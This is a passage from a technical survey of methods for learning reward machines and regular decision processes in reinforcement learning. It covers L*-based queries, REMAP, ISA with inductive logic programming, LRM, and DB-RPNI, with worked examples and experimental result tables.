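Gaon and Brafman also used L*, but their automaton reads raw environment states, each paired with the action that led to it, and accepts histories that end in a reward. If the task has several kinds of reward, the agent learns one automaton for each. To answer a membership query, the agent carries out the actions in the queried sequence. If the environment departs from the sequence, the agent explores as usual until the episode ends and stores the trace for later use. After a fixed number of failures, the agent gives up and labels the sequence as unrewarded, as AFRAI does, but Gaon and Brafman describe no step for changing the label later.

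Gaon and Brafman prove that the L* version converges to an optimal policy with probability 1. In the proof, the agent keeps trying to produce each sequence until it succeeds, which works only if the environment can produce that sequence. When the alphabet consists of raw states, many sequences are impossible, such as one in which a robot jumps across the room in a single step, and the agent would keep trying forever. The version they ran does give up, so the theorem does not cover it.

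An agent that knows how its environment behaves avoids this dilemma. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020) assumes that the agent knows every transition probability and lacks only the rewards. The agent can then work out whether a sequence is attainable. If it is not, any answer is acceptable, because the agent can never use it. If the sequence is attainable, and the best plan produces it with probability $\alpha$, then $n$ attempts produce it at least once with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^n$.

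*Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, the extended version, computes such plans with a model checker, a program that analyses all possible behaviours of a system. The planner pairs each position in the environment with the number of queried events that have occurred so far. It then finds, in polynomial time, either the plan most likely to complete the sequence or the one that needs the fewest steps on average, including steps lost to restarts.

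The extended version also changes how the agent decides when to doubt a hypothesis. A domain expert supplies an average reward per step that the agent should be able to achieve. If even the best policy under the hypothesis machine falls short of this figure, the agent takes the machine to be wrong and acts at random until it finds a counterexample. Otherwise it follows the policy until a reward contradicts the machine. If the expert's figure is achievable, the agent will eventually achieve it with probability 1. The policy may still not be optimal, because if the expert sets the figure too low, the agent may settle for a machine that misses some rewards. If the figure is too high to achieve, the agent never stops searching for counterexamples.

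In three small simulated domains, where moves failed 5% of the time, the agent learned the correct machine. It needed 835 membership queries on average for a treasure hunt, 850 for a small grid puzzle and 6,060 for a robot delivering mail and doughnuts. The learned delivery machine had two fewer states than the one the experimenters had written, because L* always finds the smallest equivalent machine.

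### Asking for comparisons

All these methods must observe numerical rewards. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, replace membership queries with comparisons, which a person might find easier. The teacher says which of two sequences is better, or that they are equally good. Their algorithm, REMAP, fills the cells of the observation table with variables instead of rewards. It merges the variables of two sequences if the teacher calls them equally good, and stores an inequality if the teacher prefers one. REMAP can then check whether the table is closed and consistent without knowing the values, and a constraint solver picks values that satisfy all the inequalities.

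In the coffee task, the teacher would rate $c$ and $o$ as equal and prefer $c, o$ to both. This gives two variables with $x < y$. If the possible rewards are 0 and 1, only one assignment satisfies this constraint. If they are 0, 1 and 5, three assignments do, and comparisons alone cannot distinguish them. REMAP resolves this with equivalence queries, because its teacher returns the correct value with each counterexample. The teacher therefore still has to supply numbers, but only for a few sequences, since REMAP makes at most $n+v-1$ equivalence queries for a machine with $n$ states and $v$ possible outputs.

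Ranking the sequences takes somewhat more questions than asking for their rewards. In the experiments, a table with $N$ sequences needed about $0.21\,N\ln N$ comparisons. For 1,000 sequences, that is roughly 1,460 comparisons, while L* would make 1,000 membership queries.

When the teacher in REMAP cannot check a whole machine, it can test the machine on random sequences instead. It must test 369 sequences for the first hypothesis and 993 for the tenth to have at least a 95% chance of ending with a machine that errs on at most 1% of sequences drawn the same way as the tests. A machine that is wrong only on long, rare sequences can therefore pass. On 14 tasks from OfficeWorld and a Minecraft-like grid, the version with exact equivalence queries always found the correct machine, and the version with random tests found it more often as the number of tests grew.

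The teachers in these experiments were programs that computed every answer from the true machine, so their answers were always consistent. People sometimes give inconsistent answers, a problem Hsiung and colleagues leave to future work. People may also find the question harder than it looks, because they must compare the rewards for the last event of each sequence, not the totals. For example, $c, o$ ranks above $c, o, c$ even though the coffee arrives in both. Someone who judged each episode as a whole would call them equal, and REMAP would learn the wrong machine.

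### What queries gain and what they cost

The main advantage of querying is that the agent tests sequences it would have no reason to try while pursuing reward. In the coffee task, the first L* table includes $c, c, o$ and shows that a second cup does no harm. JIRP's state-merging version instead chooses the transition for a second cup arbitrarily and corrects it only if an episode contradicts it.

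Answering queries takes time in the environment. With 500 attempts of 200 steps each, a query that AFRAI fails to answer uses 100,000 steps, half the number it needed to solve the first office task. If the total for that task includes the steps spent on queries, at most two queries can have run to the limit. AFRAI also updates only the query Q-function during these episodes, so the agent gets little practice at the task itself, whereas Gaon and Brafman's agent learns about the task from every stored trace.

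Their experiments are the most direct comparison of active and passive learning, because they ran L* and the passive state-merging algorithm EDSM with the same reinforcement learners. One setting was a row of levers that gave a reward for particular sequences of pulls, such as the first lever four times and then the third. The agent can produce any sequence in this setting, and L* did much better than EDSM, whose intermediate automata were often too large or wrong.

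The other setting was a 5-by-5 grid with stains to clean and fruit to pick, where moves went astray 40% of the time and other actions failed at the same rate. When fruit earned a reward only after all the stains were gone, EDSM led to good policies and L* made little progress. The agent could seldom produce the sequences L* needed for its queries, so its answers were poor and the resulting automata were large and overfitted to the map. When the reward instead required two moves to the right just before picking fruit, L* reached the optimal policy and EDSM did not. Neither reached it when both rewards were present. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024), a later paper on learning reward machines, describes Gaon and Brafman's L* approach as sample inefficient. The stain-cleaning results fit that description, but the lever results show that the inefficiency comes mostly from the difficulty of producing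 the sequences, not from L* itself.

Researchers have since adapted L* to random rewards and to expert demonstrations, and Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay applied active inference to raw state trajectories in 2026. Outside simulation, a membership query can also be dangerous, because the agent has to carry out the sequence to learn its reward. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* identifies safe learning in such environments as an open problem.

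## ISA: subgoal automata from inductive logic programming

JIRP and AFRAI treat each label as a single symbol, so a label containing coffee and mail is unrelated to one containing only coffee. ISA (Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning) instead learns conditions on individual propositions. It represents the automaton as a logic program and uses a general-purpose learner of logic programs to find it. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues first published the method in 2019 and give the fullest account of it in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

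### Logic programs and how to learn them

In answer set programming, a programmer writes down rules and a solver works out what follows from them. A rule has a head and a body, separated by the sign `:-`, which means "if":

```
slippery :- wet, not salted.
```

The road is slippery if it is wet and nothing in the program shows that it is salted. A rule without a body is called a fact. An answer set is a collection of statements that satisfies every rule and contains only what the rules support. If the program also contains the fact `wet.`, its only answer set consists of `wet` and `slippery`. Adding the fact `salted.` removes `slippery` from the answer set.

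Inductive logic programming infers rules from the conclusions they should produce. ISA uses ILASP (Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs), which takes known background rules, a space of candidate rules, and examples. Each example lists statements that must or must not appear in an answer set, and may include facts that apply only to that example. ILASP returns the shortest set of candidate rules that, combined with the background rules, covers every example.

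Suppose the background is `wet :- rain.` and there are three candidates: `slippery.`, `slippery :- wet.` and `slippery :- not wet.` One example adds the fact `rain.` and requires `slippery`. The other adds nothing and forbids `slippery`. The first candidate fails the second example and the third fails both, so ILASP returns `slippery :- wet.`

### The coffee automaton as a program

In ISA, the examples are traces. A goal trace, from an episode that ended in success, must finish in the accepting state $u_A$. A dead-end trace must finish in the rejecting state $u_R$, and an incomplete trace must finish in neither. ISA needs only the outcome of each trace, not the reward at each step.

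In ISA's version of the coffee task, the first delivery ends the episode in success and stepping on a decoration ($d$) ends it in failure. The coffee machine and the office can also share a square, so $c$ and $o$ can hold at the same step. The smallest automaton has four states and five edges, where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not":

| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | $u_1$ | $c \wedge \neg o$ |
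| $u_0$ | $u_A$ | $c \wedge o$ |
| $u_0$ | $u_R$ | $d \wedge \neg c$ |
| $u_1$ | $u_A$ | $o$ |
| $u_1$ | $u_R$ | $d \wedge \neg o$ |

If no condition holds, the automaton stays where it is. The first edge becomes one fact and two rules, in which `blocked` stands for the symbol $\bar\varphi$ in the original notation:

```
ed(u0, u1, 1).
blocked(u0, u1, 1, T) :- not obs(c, T), step(T).
blocked(u0, u1, 1, T) :- obs(o, T), step(T).
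```

The fact states that edge number 1 runs from $u_0$ to $u_1$. The rules block the edge at step $T$ if the agent does not observe coffee, or if it observes the office. A background rule lets the agent take any edge that nothing blocks:

```
fires(X, Y, E, T) :- not blocked(X, Y, E, T), ed(X, Y, E), step(T).
```

Further background rules start the automaton in $u_0$, move it along the edges that fire, and derive `accept` or `reject` from its final state. On the trace $c, o$, neither blocking rule applies at the first step, so the automaton moves to $u_1$. At the second step, the edge from $u_1$ to $u_A$ fires, and the program derives `accept`. ILASP has to learn only the edges, because the background rules already define how an automaton runs.

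Learning when an edge is blocked, instead of when it fires, keeps the candidate space small. A rule for firing would have to contain the whole condition. A condition can require, forbid or ignore each of OfficeWorld's eight propositions, so there would be $3^8 = 6{,}561$ possible rules per edge. A condition fails if any part of it fails, so each blocking rule needs only one proposition or its negation. Sixteen blocking rules and the fact that the edge exists are enough to build any of the 6,561 conditions.

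### Labels the agent has never seen

Eight propositions give 256 possible labels, and $c \wedge \neg o$ holds for 64 of them. Suppose the agent has only picked up coffee on squares with nothing else on them. If it then finds coffee and mail together, the condition still holds and the automaton moves to $u_1$. A machine with one arrow per label has a separate arrow for coffee with mail, which JIRP's solver would have set arbitrarily because no trace constrained it.

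The generalisation can also be wrong. Before the agent has found coffee and office on the same square, ILASP can use the shorter condition $c$ for the first edge. When the agent then reaches such a square, the episode ends in success, but the automaton moves to $u_1$. The new trace forces ILASP to add an edge from $u_0$ to $u_A$ with condition $c \wedge o$. When two edges lead from one state to different states, ISA also requires one of them to forbid a proposition that the other requires, so the first condition becomes $c \wedge \neg o$. The same requirement can put $\neg c$ on the decoration edge, even though decorations never share a square with coffee in these grids. A negated proposition in a learned condition may therefore come from this requirement and not from the task.

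### Growing the automaton

ISA starts with the initial state and the two final states. Like JIRP, it adds a state only when no smaller automaton covers every stored trace, so the result has the fewest states possible for a fixed limit on the number of edges between two states. For the task "coffee or mail, then the office", the smallest automaton has four states if two edges may join the same pair of states, and five if only one may. If getting either coffee or mail completes the task, both edges must run from the same state to $u_A$, so adding states doesn't help if the limit is one.

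Renaming the intermediate states doesn't change what an automaton does, so an automaton with three of them appears six times in the search space. ISA removes the duplicates by numbering the states in the order a breadth-first search from $u_0$ reaches them, using a fixed ordering of the edge conditions to break ties. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that this leaves exactly one numbering for each automaton.

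The agent checks the automaton at every step. For example, if the automaton enters $u_A$ while the episode is still running, the episode stops and ILASP runs immediately with the new trace. By the same argument as for JIRP, the revisions must end if the candidate space contains a correct automaton. The final automaton may still be wrong in other environments. In a grid where the agent cannot reach the office without crossing the coffee square, ISA learns that reaching the office alone completes the task. To reduce this risk, the experiments used 50 or 100 randomly generated grids to train each automaton.

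When the automaton changes, an agent trained with QRM loses all its Q-functions. ISA can also use a hierarchical method, which learns a separate policy for satisfying each condition and controllers that choose between the edges. The policy for $c \wedge \neg o$ remains useful however the rest of the automaton changes, so only the controllers have to be relearned. However, the method lacks QRM's guarantee of an optimal policy. For example, the agent may fetch coffee from the nearest machine even when another is closer to the office.

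The automaton can also supply extra rewards for progress. ISA gives each state $u$ a potential $\Phi(u)$, the number of states minus the distance from $u$ to $u_A$, and adds $\gamma\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$ to the reward for moving from $u$ to $u'$. Distance can be the length of the longest or the shortest path. The longest path from $u_0$ to $u_A$ has two edges, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ picking up coffee adds $0.99 \cdot 3 - 2 = 0.97$ to the reward. The shortest path is the single edge $c \wedge o$, so the same step adds $0.99 \cdot 3 - 3 = -0.03$. The agent learned faster with the longest path on both coffee tasks. In OfficeWorld, the extra rewards also led the agent to counterexamples earlier, which left more time to train on the final automaton.

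### Learning times

The 2020 experiments covered three domains, with 20 runs per task and a two-hour limit on each call to ILASP. In CraftWorld, a 39-by-39 grid, the agent visits materials and tools in a required order. In WaterWorld, the agent is a ball in a box with twelve moving balls, and it must touch balls of certain colours in order. The times below are the total ILASP time per run, averaged over the runs that did not time out.

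| Task | Domain | States | Time (seconds) | Traces used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | OfficeWorld | 4 | 0.4 | 9 |
| Coffee and mail | OfficeWorld | 6 | 18.9 | 29 |
| Visit A, B, C, D | OfficeWorld | 6 | 163 | 55 |
| Plank | CraftWorld | 3 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Gold | CraftWorld | 6 | 61 | 31 |
| Axe | CraftWorld | 7 | 2,990 | 47 |
| Gem | CraftWorld | 8 | 6,179 | 117 |
| Red, green, blue | WaterWorld | 4 | 3.7 | 27 |
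| Red, green, blue, cyan | WaterWorld | 5 | 112 | 61 |

ILASP timed out in four of the 20 runs on the axe task and nine on the gem task. When it finished in time, the agent's policies performed about as well as those trained with a hand-written automaton.

Even the hardest task used only 117 traces, with an average of about five labels each. The difficulty lies in the search, because any subset of the candidate facts and rules is a possible answer, and ILASP has 68 candidates for the plank automaton and 833 for the gem automaton. ILASP also has to establish that no smaller automaton works before it reaches eight states.

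These times depend on the experimenters' restrictions. By default, they ruled out cycles, allowed only one edge between two states, and compressed the traces by deleting empty labels and immediate repetitions. The next table shows how changing one setting affected the times, in seconds.

| Setting | Coffee | Coffee and mail | Visit A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.4 | 18.9 | 163 |
| Only the relevant propositions | 0.3 | 1.5 | 9.2 |
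| No symmetry breaking | 0.5 | 277 | 1,070 |
| Cycles allowed | 0.5 | 775 | 1,962 |
| Two edges allowed between states | 1.0 | 2,253 | 19 of 20 runs timed out |
| Uncompressed traces | 1.5 | 9,315 | all runs timed out |

Symmetry breaking doesn't prevent ISA from learning any task, since it removes only duplicates. The other restrictions rely on assumptions about the task the agent has to learn. With compression, ISA can't learn a task such as "observe coffee twice in a row". Ruling out cycles works poorly when progress can be undone. In one variant of the coffee task, stepping on a decoration makes the agent drop its coffee and have to fetch more. With cycles allowed, ISA learned this automaton in 0.6 seconds. Without them, ISA needed new states for every time the agent dropped the coffee, and it found an automaton in only 10 of 20 runs, or 2 of 20 when the agent also had to deliver mail.

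### Hierarchies and larger batches of traces

Since small automata take a fraction of a second to learn, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues proposed building large ones as hierarchies, in which one automaton can call another. The first two steps of CraftWorld's gem task, wood and then the workbench, make up the whole stick task. An automaton for the gem could call the stick automaton, which ILASP learns in 0.2 seconds, and would need fewer states of its own. In 2023, the group published a method for learning hierarchies of reward machines. Some of its members have also extended the approach to cooperating agents that each learn a machine for their own part of a shared task. In 2026, Parac and colleagues still left combining hierarchies with unreliable event detectors to future work.

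The same 2026 paper used ISA as a baseline. ISA failed on WaterWorld's four-colour task even with perfect event detection, although ILASP had taken less than two minutes per run on that task in 2020. Parac and colleagues attribute the failure to how they collected traces. Their system gathered many episodes in parallel, checked the automaton only at the end of each training iteration, and then added all the conflicting traces at once. ILASP timed out on the resulting problem.

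This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and they gave ILASP a time limit of 60 minutes instead of two hours. In the original loop, about 61 traces were enough for this task because each stored trace exposes an error that the previous traces had not ruled out. A training batch in the 2026 system held 32,768 steps, or at least 218 episodes, so one wrong automaton could produce many traces that exposed the same error, and ISA has to cover all of them. Prob-IRM, the noise-tolerant method that Parac and colleagues built on ISA, solved the task with the same solver, but it is allowed to leave some traces unexplained.

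## LRM: a learned machine as memory under partial observability

JIRP and AFRAI are for agents that observe the full state of their environment and lack only the rule behind their rewards. In a partially observable environment, the agent receives an observation $o$ in place of the state $s$, and different states can produce the same observation. The agent then needs a memory to choose its actions well, even if its rewards follow a simple rule. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues proposed LRM (learned reward machine), a method that learns a reward machine to serve as this memory, in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Toro Icarte and colleagues extended the study in 2021 and published the extended version in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023.

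### The cookie domain

The running example is the cookie domain, where three rooms open onto a hallway. There is no cookie until the agent presses a button in the orange room, which makes one appear at random in the green or blue room. The agent earns a reward of 1 for eating the cookie and can then press the button again. If it presses the button before eating the cookie, that cookie disappears and a new one appears at random in one of the same two rooms. The agent sees only the room it is in, so from the hallway it cannot see whether there is a cookie or where it is. The vocabulary has a proposition for each of the four places, and others for seeing a cookie, pressing the button and eating the cookie.

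Eating a cookie always earns a reward of 1 and nothing else earns a reward, so a machine with a single state reproduces every reward. JIRP's search would return this machine, which is useless as a memory. An agent in the hallway should go to the orange room if there is no cookie and to one of the other rooms if there is, but the machine is in the same state in both cases.

Three machine states are enough for an optimal policy. In the first, the agent goes to press the button. In the second, it goes to the blue room and eats the cookie if it is there. If the blue room is empty, the machine moves to the third state, in which the agent goes to the green room. Toro Icarte and colleagues considered searching for machines that support the best policy, but judged that this would take too much computation, because comparing two candidates would require finding an optimal policy for each.

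They aimed instead for a machine with four states, which track everything the agent can infer about the cookie.

| State | What the agent can infer | Chance of a cookie in the green room |
|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | there is no cookie | 0 |
| $u_1$ | the cookie is in the green or the blue room | 1/2 |
| $u_2$ | the cookie is in the green room | 1 |
| $u_3$ | the cookie is in the blue room | 0 |

Pressing the button leads to $u_1$. From there, the machine moves to $u_2$ if the agent sees a cookie in the green room or finds the blue room empty, and to $u_3$ if the agent sees a cookie in the blue room or finds the green room empty. Eating the cookie leads back to $u_0$.

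Rens and Raskin recovered this four-state machine with L* in all ten trials, each taking about a second. However, they had used the machine itself to generate the rewards. L* distinguishes states only by their rewards, so nothing in the original domain would lead it to find four states.

### Perfect reward machines

A reward machine is perfect if its state, together with the current observation and action, predicts the next observation and reward as well as the whole history does. Formally, let $h_t$ be the sequence of all observations and actions up to and including step $t$. Every such history that any policy can generate must satisfy

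$$\Pr(r_t, o_{t+1} \mid h_t) = \Pr(r_t, o_{t+1} \mid x_t, o_t, a_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the state of the machine at step $t$. The one-state machine fails this test because it allows only one prediction about what the agent will see on entering the green room, while the correct chance of a cookie may be 0, 1/2 or 1. The three-state machine fails too. It has no state for a cookie that the agent saw in the blue room and left there. An agent with an optimal policy would never leave it, but the definition covers all policies.

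Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that a perfect machine exists if the agent can reach only finitely many belief states. A belief state is a probability distribution over the states of the environment, given the history so far. They construct a machine with one state per belief state, whose transitions follow how each new observation changes the belief. The proof also introduces a proposition for every action-observation pair, so it guarantees a perfect machine for some vocabulary, but not necessarily the one the designer supplied. If the agent can reach infinitely many belief states, there may be no suitable machine. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) describes an environment with only three hidden states in which even reproducing the expected return takes an unbounded number of machine states.

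Perfect machines are useful because of a second theorem. If a policy is optimal among those that use only the current observation and the state of a perfect machine, it is optimal among all policies, including those that use the whole history. An imperfect machine can also support an optimal policy, as the three-state cookie machine shows, so a perfect machine can contain more memory than the task needs. Malegaonkar and colleagues give another example, in which an agent sees an object, walks down a corridor and must then choose the matching branch. Storing the object is enough to choose the branch, but a machine that stores only the object is not perfect, because many squares of the corridor look the same and the next observation depends on how far along the agent is.

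### Counting the labels that can come next

One way to find a perfect machine would be to fit a predictive model for every candidate and keep the candidate with the best predictions. This would be very slow, especially if the observations are images. LRM works with labels instead, and considers only which labels can come next, not how likely they are. Let $N_{u,\ell}$ be the set of labels that appear in the traces immediately after the machine has read label $\ell$ and is in state $u$. Among machines with at most $u_{\max}$ states, LRM looks for the one that minimises

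$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \log \big|N_{x_{i,t},\,\ell_{i,t}}\big|,$$

where $i$ ranges over the traces and $t$ over their steps. Each term is the cost of predicting the next label if every label in the set is equally likely.

For example, an agent might go through the hallway to the orange room and press the button. It might then return to the hallway, find the blue room empty, return to the hallway again and find a cookie in the green room. If the training traces contain everything that can happen in the environment, and we ignore steps that repeat the previous label, the one-state and four-state machines differ only on steps out of the hallway. This is because everywhere else the current label already determines which labels can follow.

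| Step out of the hallway | State (four-state machine) | Labels that can follow | Cost, four states | Cost, one state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pressing the button | $u_0$ | orange; green empty; blue empty | $\log 3 = 1.10$ | $\log 5 = 1.61$ |
| After pressing the button | $u_1$ | orange; green or blue, each with or without a cookie | $\log 5 = 1.61$ | $\log 5 = 1.61$ |
| After finding blue empty | $u_2$ | orange; green with a cookie; blue empty | $\log 3 = 1.10$ | $\log 5 = 1.61$ |
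| Total | | | 3.81 | 4.83 |

The four-state machine has a lower sum because it rules out labels that the one-state machine has to allow. The sum does not include rewards. Once LRM has chosen the transitions, it sets each reward output to the average reward observed for that state and label.

The objective does not penalise size either, so with little data a machine can reach a lower objective value by using spare states to memorise the traces. On cookie training sets of 1,000 steps, the lowest average value that Toro Icarte and colleagues found was 12.6 with at most five states and 6.5 with at most ten, although a perfect machine needs only four. With a million steps, the values were 26,462.6 and 26,461.7, so the extra states made almost no difference.

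### A hidden force that the objective misses

If the agent tries every action often enough and the traces grow without limit, every perfect machine with at most $u_{\max}$ states minimises the objective. But an imperfect machine may also minimise it. A NeurIPS (2019) reviewer asked when the objective would be a poor proxy, and the published paper contains a case where it is.

In this example, the agent earns a reward for eating a cookie, but an unseen force pulls it down, so trying to move up usually moves it down. Pressing a button switches the force off, and pressing it again switches it back on. The best policy is to press the button and then go to the cookie. A perfect machine has two states, one for each setting of the force, and pressing the button switches between them.

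The vocabulary consists of pressing the button and eating the cookie. With the force on, the agent is less likely to reach the cookie but can still do so, so the same labels can follow in both states. Splitting one state into two therefore doesn't shrink any set $N_{u,\ell}$, and a one-state machine scores as well as the perfect one. LRM may miss any hidden change that affects only the probabilities of events.

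The objective is also sensitive to detector errors because it counts possibilities. A single false label enlarges a set $N_{u,\ell}$ as much as a common, correct one. Toro Icarte and colleagues list noisy detectors among the problems they did not solve.

### Searching for the machine

Before the search, LRM can compress the traces by removing consecutive repeats of a label, which reduces a million steps in the cookie domain to about 49,000. Labels will still repeat when the agent uses the machine, so LRM requires that if a label leads into a state, an immediate repeat of that label keeps the machine in that state. As with ISA, compression loses information when the number of repeats matters.

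The 2021 study compared four ways of minimising the objective. Two were exact solvers, one for integer programming and one for constraint programming, which can prove a solution optimal given enough time. The other two were local searches, which start with a random machine, evaluate its neighbours (all machines that differ from it in one transition), and move to the best one. The first restarts from a new random machine when no neighbour is better. The second, tabu search, keeps a list of the last 100 machines it visited and moves to the best neighbour not on the list, even if that neighbour is worse.

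The comparison covered three domains, four training set sizes and two limits on the number of states, with five training sets for each combination, for a total of 120 instances. Each solver had ten minutes per instance on 62 processor cores. The table shows how often each solver found the best solution, and a tie counts for every solver involved.

| Steps in the training set | Instances | Integer programming | Constraint programming | Local search with restarts | Tabu search |
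|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 30 | 29 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 8 | 21 | 18 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 0 | 6 | 27 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 30 | 0 | 4 | 30 | 8 |
| All | 120 | 38 | 60 | 85 | 28 |

The exact solvers did best on small training sets, but LRM starts with 200,000 steps of random exploration, and at that size local search with restarts was clearly better. In 2019, Toro Icarte and colleagues had chosen tabu search after also trying integer programming and evolutionary algorithms. Tabu search came last in the table, but its average objective value (lower is better) was only 1% higher than that of local search with restarts. In their 2019 experiments, most machines found by tabu search did at least as well on this objective as a hand-written perfect machine on the same traces. Where a machine did better than the perfect one, the reason was gaps in the training data.

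### Learning a policy with the machine

After the initial exploration, LRM searches for a machine and the agent begins to learn a policy over pairs of observation and machine state. If a label appears outside the current set $N_{u,\ell}$, LRM adds the trace to its training set and searches again, even if the machine predicted every reward correctly. LRM adopts the new machine only if its cost is lower than the current machine's, and the agent then relearns its policy from scratch.

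QRM must be modified for this setting because its shared updates are sound only if a step is equally likely in every machine state. Finding a cookie in the green room is impossible in $u_0$ and $u_3$, so that experience should not affect their Q-functions. LRM therefore updates a state's Q-function only if the observed label belongs to that state's set of possible next labels. This filter fails in the hidden-force example, where the same labels are possible in both states but the moves have different outcomes.

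Toro Icarte and colleagues tested LRM in three domains that had the same layout of rooms and in which 5% of moves failed. In the cookie domain, episodes lasted 5,000 steps. In the symbol domain, a symbol in the orange room, sometimes with an arrow, showed the agent which symbol in the other rooms to go to. A correct choice gave a reward of 1 and a wrong choice gave −1. In the 2-keys domain, the agent had to open two doors to reach a cup of coffee. The keys were in random rooms, and the agent could carry only one at a time.

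The experiments paired LRM with two neural-network learners, DDQN (a standard form of deep Q-learning) and DQRM (a deep version of the modified QRM). The baselines were A3C, ACER and PPO, each with a recurrent network (an LSTM) as memory, and DDQN with the last ten observations as input. All baselines also received the labels.

In the 2021 results, LRM reached an optimal policy in the cookie domain and a nearly optimal one in the symbol domain. In the 2-keys domain, LRM learned a considerably better policy with DQRM than with DDQN. The baselines did better than random behaviour in every domain but made little progress, even though the evaluation favoured them. Their curves showed the best result of any run in each period, while LRM's showed the median of 30 runs.

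In a separate test on the 2-keys domain, both learners used the same hand-written perfect machine. After a million training steps, the DQRM agent finished an example episode in 83 steps and the DDQN agent in 102. Early in training, the DDQN agent spent much of its time pushing against the second door without a key. DQRM has a separate network for the final stage, when the agent holds the last key, so it did not confuse that stage with earlier ones.

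The recurrent baselines probably failed in the cookie domain because of problems in training, not because the domain requires a large memory. *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades* (2023) shows that three flip-flops, each storing one bit, are enough to predict how the domain evolves, and the LSTMs had at least 64 units. The 2026 experiments by Malegaonkar and colleagues suggest that poor exploration can be part of the training problem. In their corridor task, where the agent could see only a few squares around it, an LSTM chose the correct branch 50% of the time, no better than chance. With an added reward for visiting unfamiliar observations, it did so 98% of the time. But on a task that required memorising an invisible path, the LSTM stayed at 17% with the same bonus, while a newer type of memory network rose from 17% to 63%. These results come from other environments, but they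 make the 2019 comparison weak evidence against recurrent memory in general.

The cookie domain has since become a benchmark for learning regular decision processes, in which an automaton captures the environment's dynamics as well as its rewards. In *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (2024), three algorithms all learned automata that supported an optimal policy, but the automata had between 91 and 220 states. Two of the algorithms build separate states for each time step, and none has a designer's vocabulary to summarise the observations.

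### Transition machines

LRM uses one machine both to predict rewards and to track hidden changes in the environment. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) instead uses a reward machine to capture how rewards depend on the past and a transition machine to capture how the next observation depends on it. With the two separated, the smallest consistent machine of each kind is again the right target, and a state-merging algorithm can search for it directly.

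In the paper's example, an agent must collect a key, use it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa in another room. Sitting down too early ends the episode without a reward. The smallest reward machine has two states, one for before the visit to the toilet and one for after. It ignores the key, because having the key never changes the reward for sitting on the sofa. But without the key, an agent that tries to enter the locked room stays in the corridor. The smallest transition machine therefore also has two states, one for before the agent finds the key and one for after. The agent learns its policy over triples of observation, reward-machine state and transition-machine state.

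Both machines change state when they read a label. For each observation and action, the reward machine outputs a reward and the transition machine outputs the next observation. The learning algorithm, DB-RPNI, merges nodes of a prefix tree, as JIRP's RPNI-RM does. It rejects a merge that would give the same observation and action two different outputs. DB-RPNI first learns the transition machine, then adds that machine's state to every observation in the traces before learning the reward machine.

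Including the transition machine's state in the observations keeps the reward machine from duplicating it. If the agent were rewarded for entering the locked room, the same move from the corridor would sometimes earn a reward and sometimes not, depending on whether the agent held the key. A reward machine learned from the original traces would therefore need a state for holding the key, which the transition machine already tracks.

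The algorithm also shortens the traces by removing observation-action pairs that always have the same output and labels that the designer knows have no effect, such as "no event". DB-RPNI returns the smallest correct machine if the traces cover all of that machine's states and transitions and contain a conflicting output for every two prefixes that lead to different states.

Wu and colleagues compared its speed with that of two earlier methods, Abate and colleagues' 2023 method based on hidden Markov models and the integer-programming method of *Detecting Hidden Triggers*. The times below are in seconds.

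| Grid | Task phases | Traces | DB-RPNI | Hidden Markov model | Integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 3 | 275 | 1.3 | 104.0 | 5.3 |
| 4 by 4 | 4 | 500 | 3.9 | over 6,000 | about 5,500 |
| 5 by 5 | 5 | 6,000 | 56.1 | timed out | timed out |

DB-RPNI found the correct automaton on the largest of these grids. Wu and colleagues did not test LRM because, they argued, the running time and quality of a local search depend on its settings. Their results therefore show a large gain over two other methods that turn the problem into a harder one, but they don't show whether DB-RPNI is faster or more accurate than LRM.

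They also tested DB-RPNI on a random 25-by-25 grid, with a true transition machine of seven states and a true reward machine of three. In 412 seconds, it learned a seven-state transition machine and a two-state reward machine from 1,000 traces. The learned reward machine has three states in the discussion of the results, but two in the results table and the policy experiment. Two may be enough if the third is the terminal state, where there are no more rewards to predict. A Q-learning agent that used both learned machines converged to an optimal policy.

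Adding the transition machine's state to the observations made a large difference. Without it, the reward machine learned from 1,000 traces had 218 states, and the one learned from 10,000 had 15. When Wu and colleagues left in the labels that had no effect, the run with 1,000 traces had not finished after two days, and the run with 10,000 produced a transition machine with one state too many.

DB-RPNI works only in deterministic environments, where the same history and action always lead to the same observation. It therefore can't handle the cookie domain, where the button places the cookie at random, or the hidden-force example, where an attempt to move up can have two outcomes. In both cases, the algorithm would treat two chance outcomes as a conflict and fail to merge nodes that should be merged. Wu and colleagues suggest using probabilistic automata to extend the method to random environments.

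## RegORL: guarantees for learning regular decision processes

Unlike DB-RPNI, the 2023 algorithm RegORL can handle environments with random outcomes. It learns one automaton for both the dynamics and the rewards of a regular decision process, and has a proven bound on the amount of data it needs.

### Environments driven by an automaton

*Regular Decision Processes* (Brafman and De Giacomo, 2019) proposed the model for environments whose behaviour depends on the past. For example, a car is more likely to skid if it has rained and the sun has not come out since. In one of the paper's examples, a driver who sets out after rain and a frost that has not lifted has a 10% chance of arriving with a damaged car and a 10% chance of not arriving at all. After rain and cold weather without frost, each chance is 1%.

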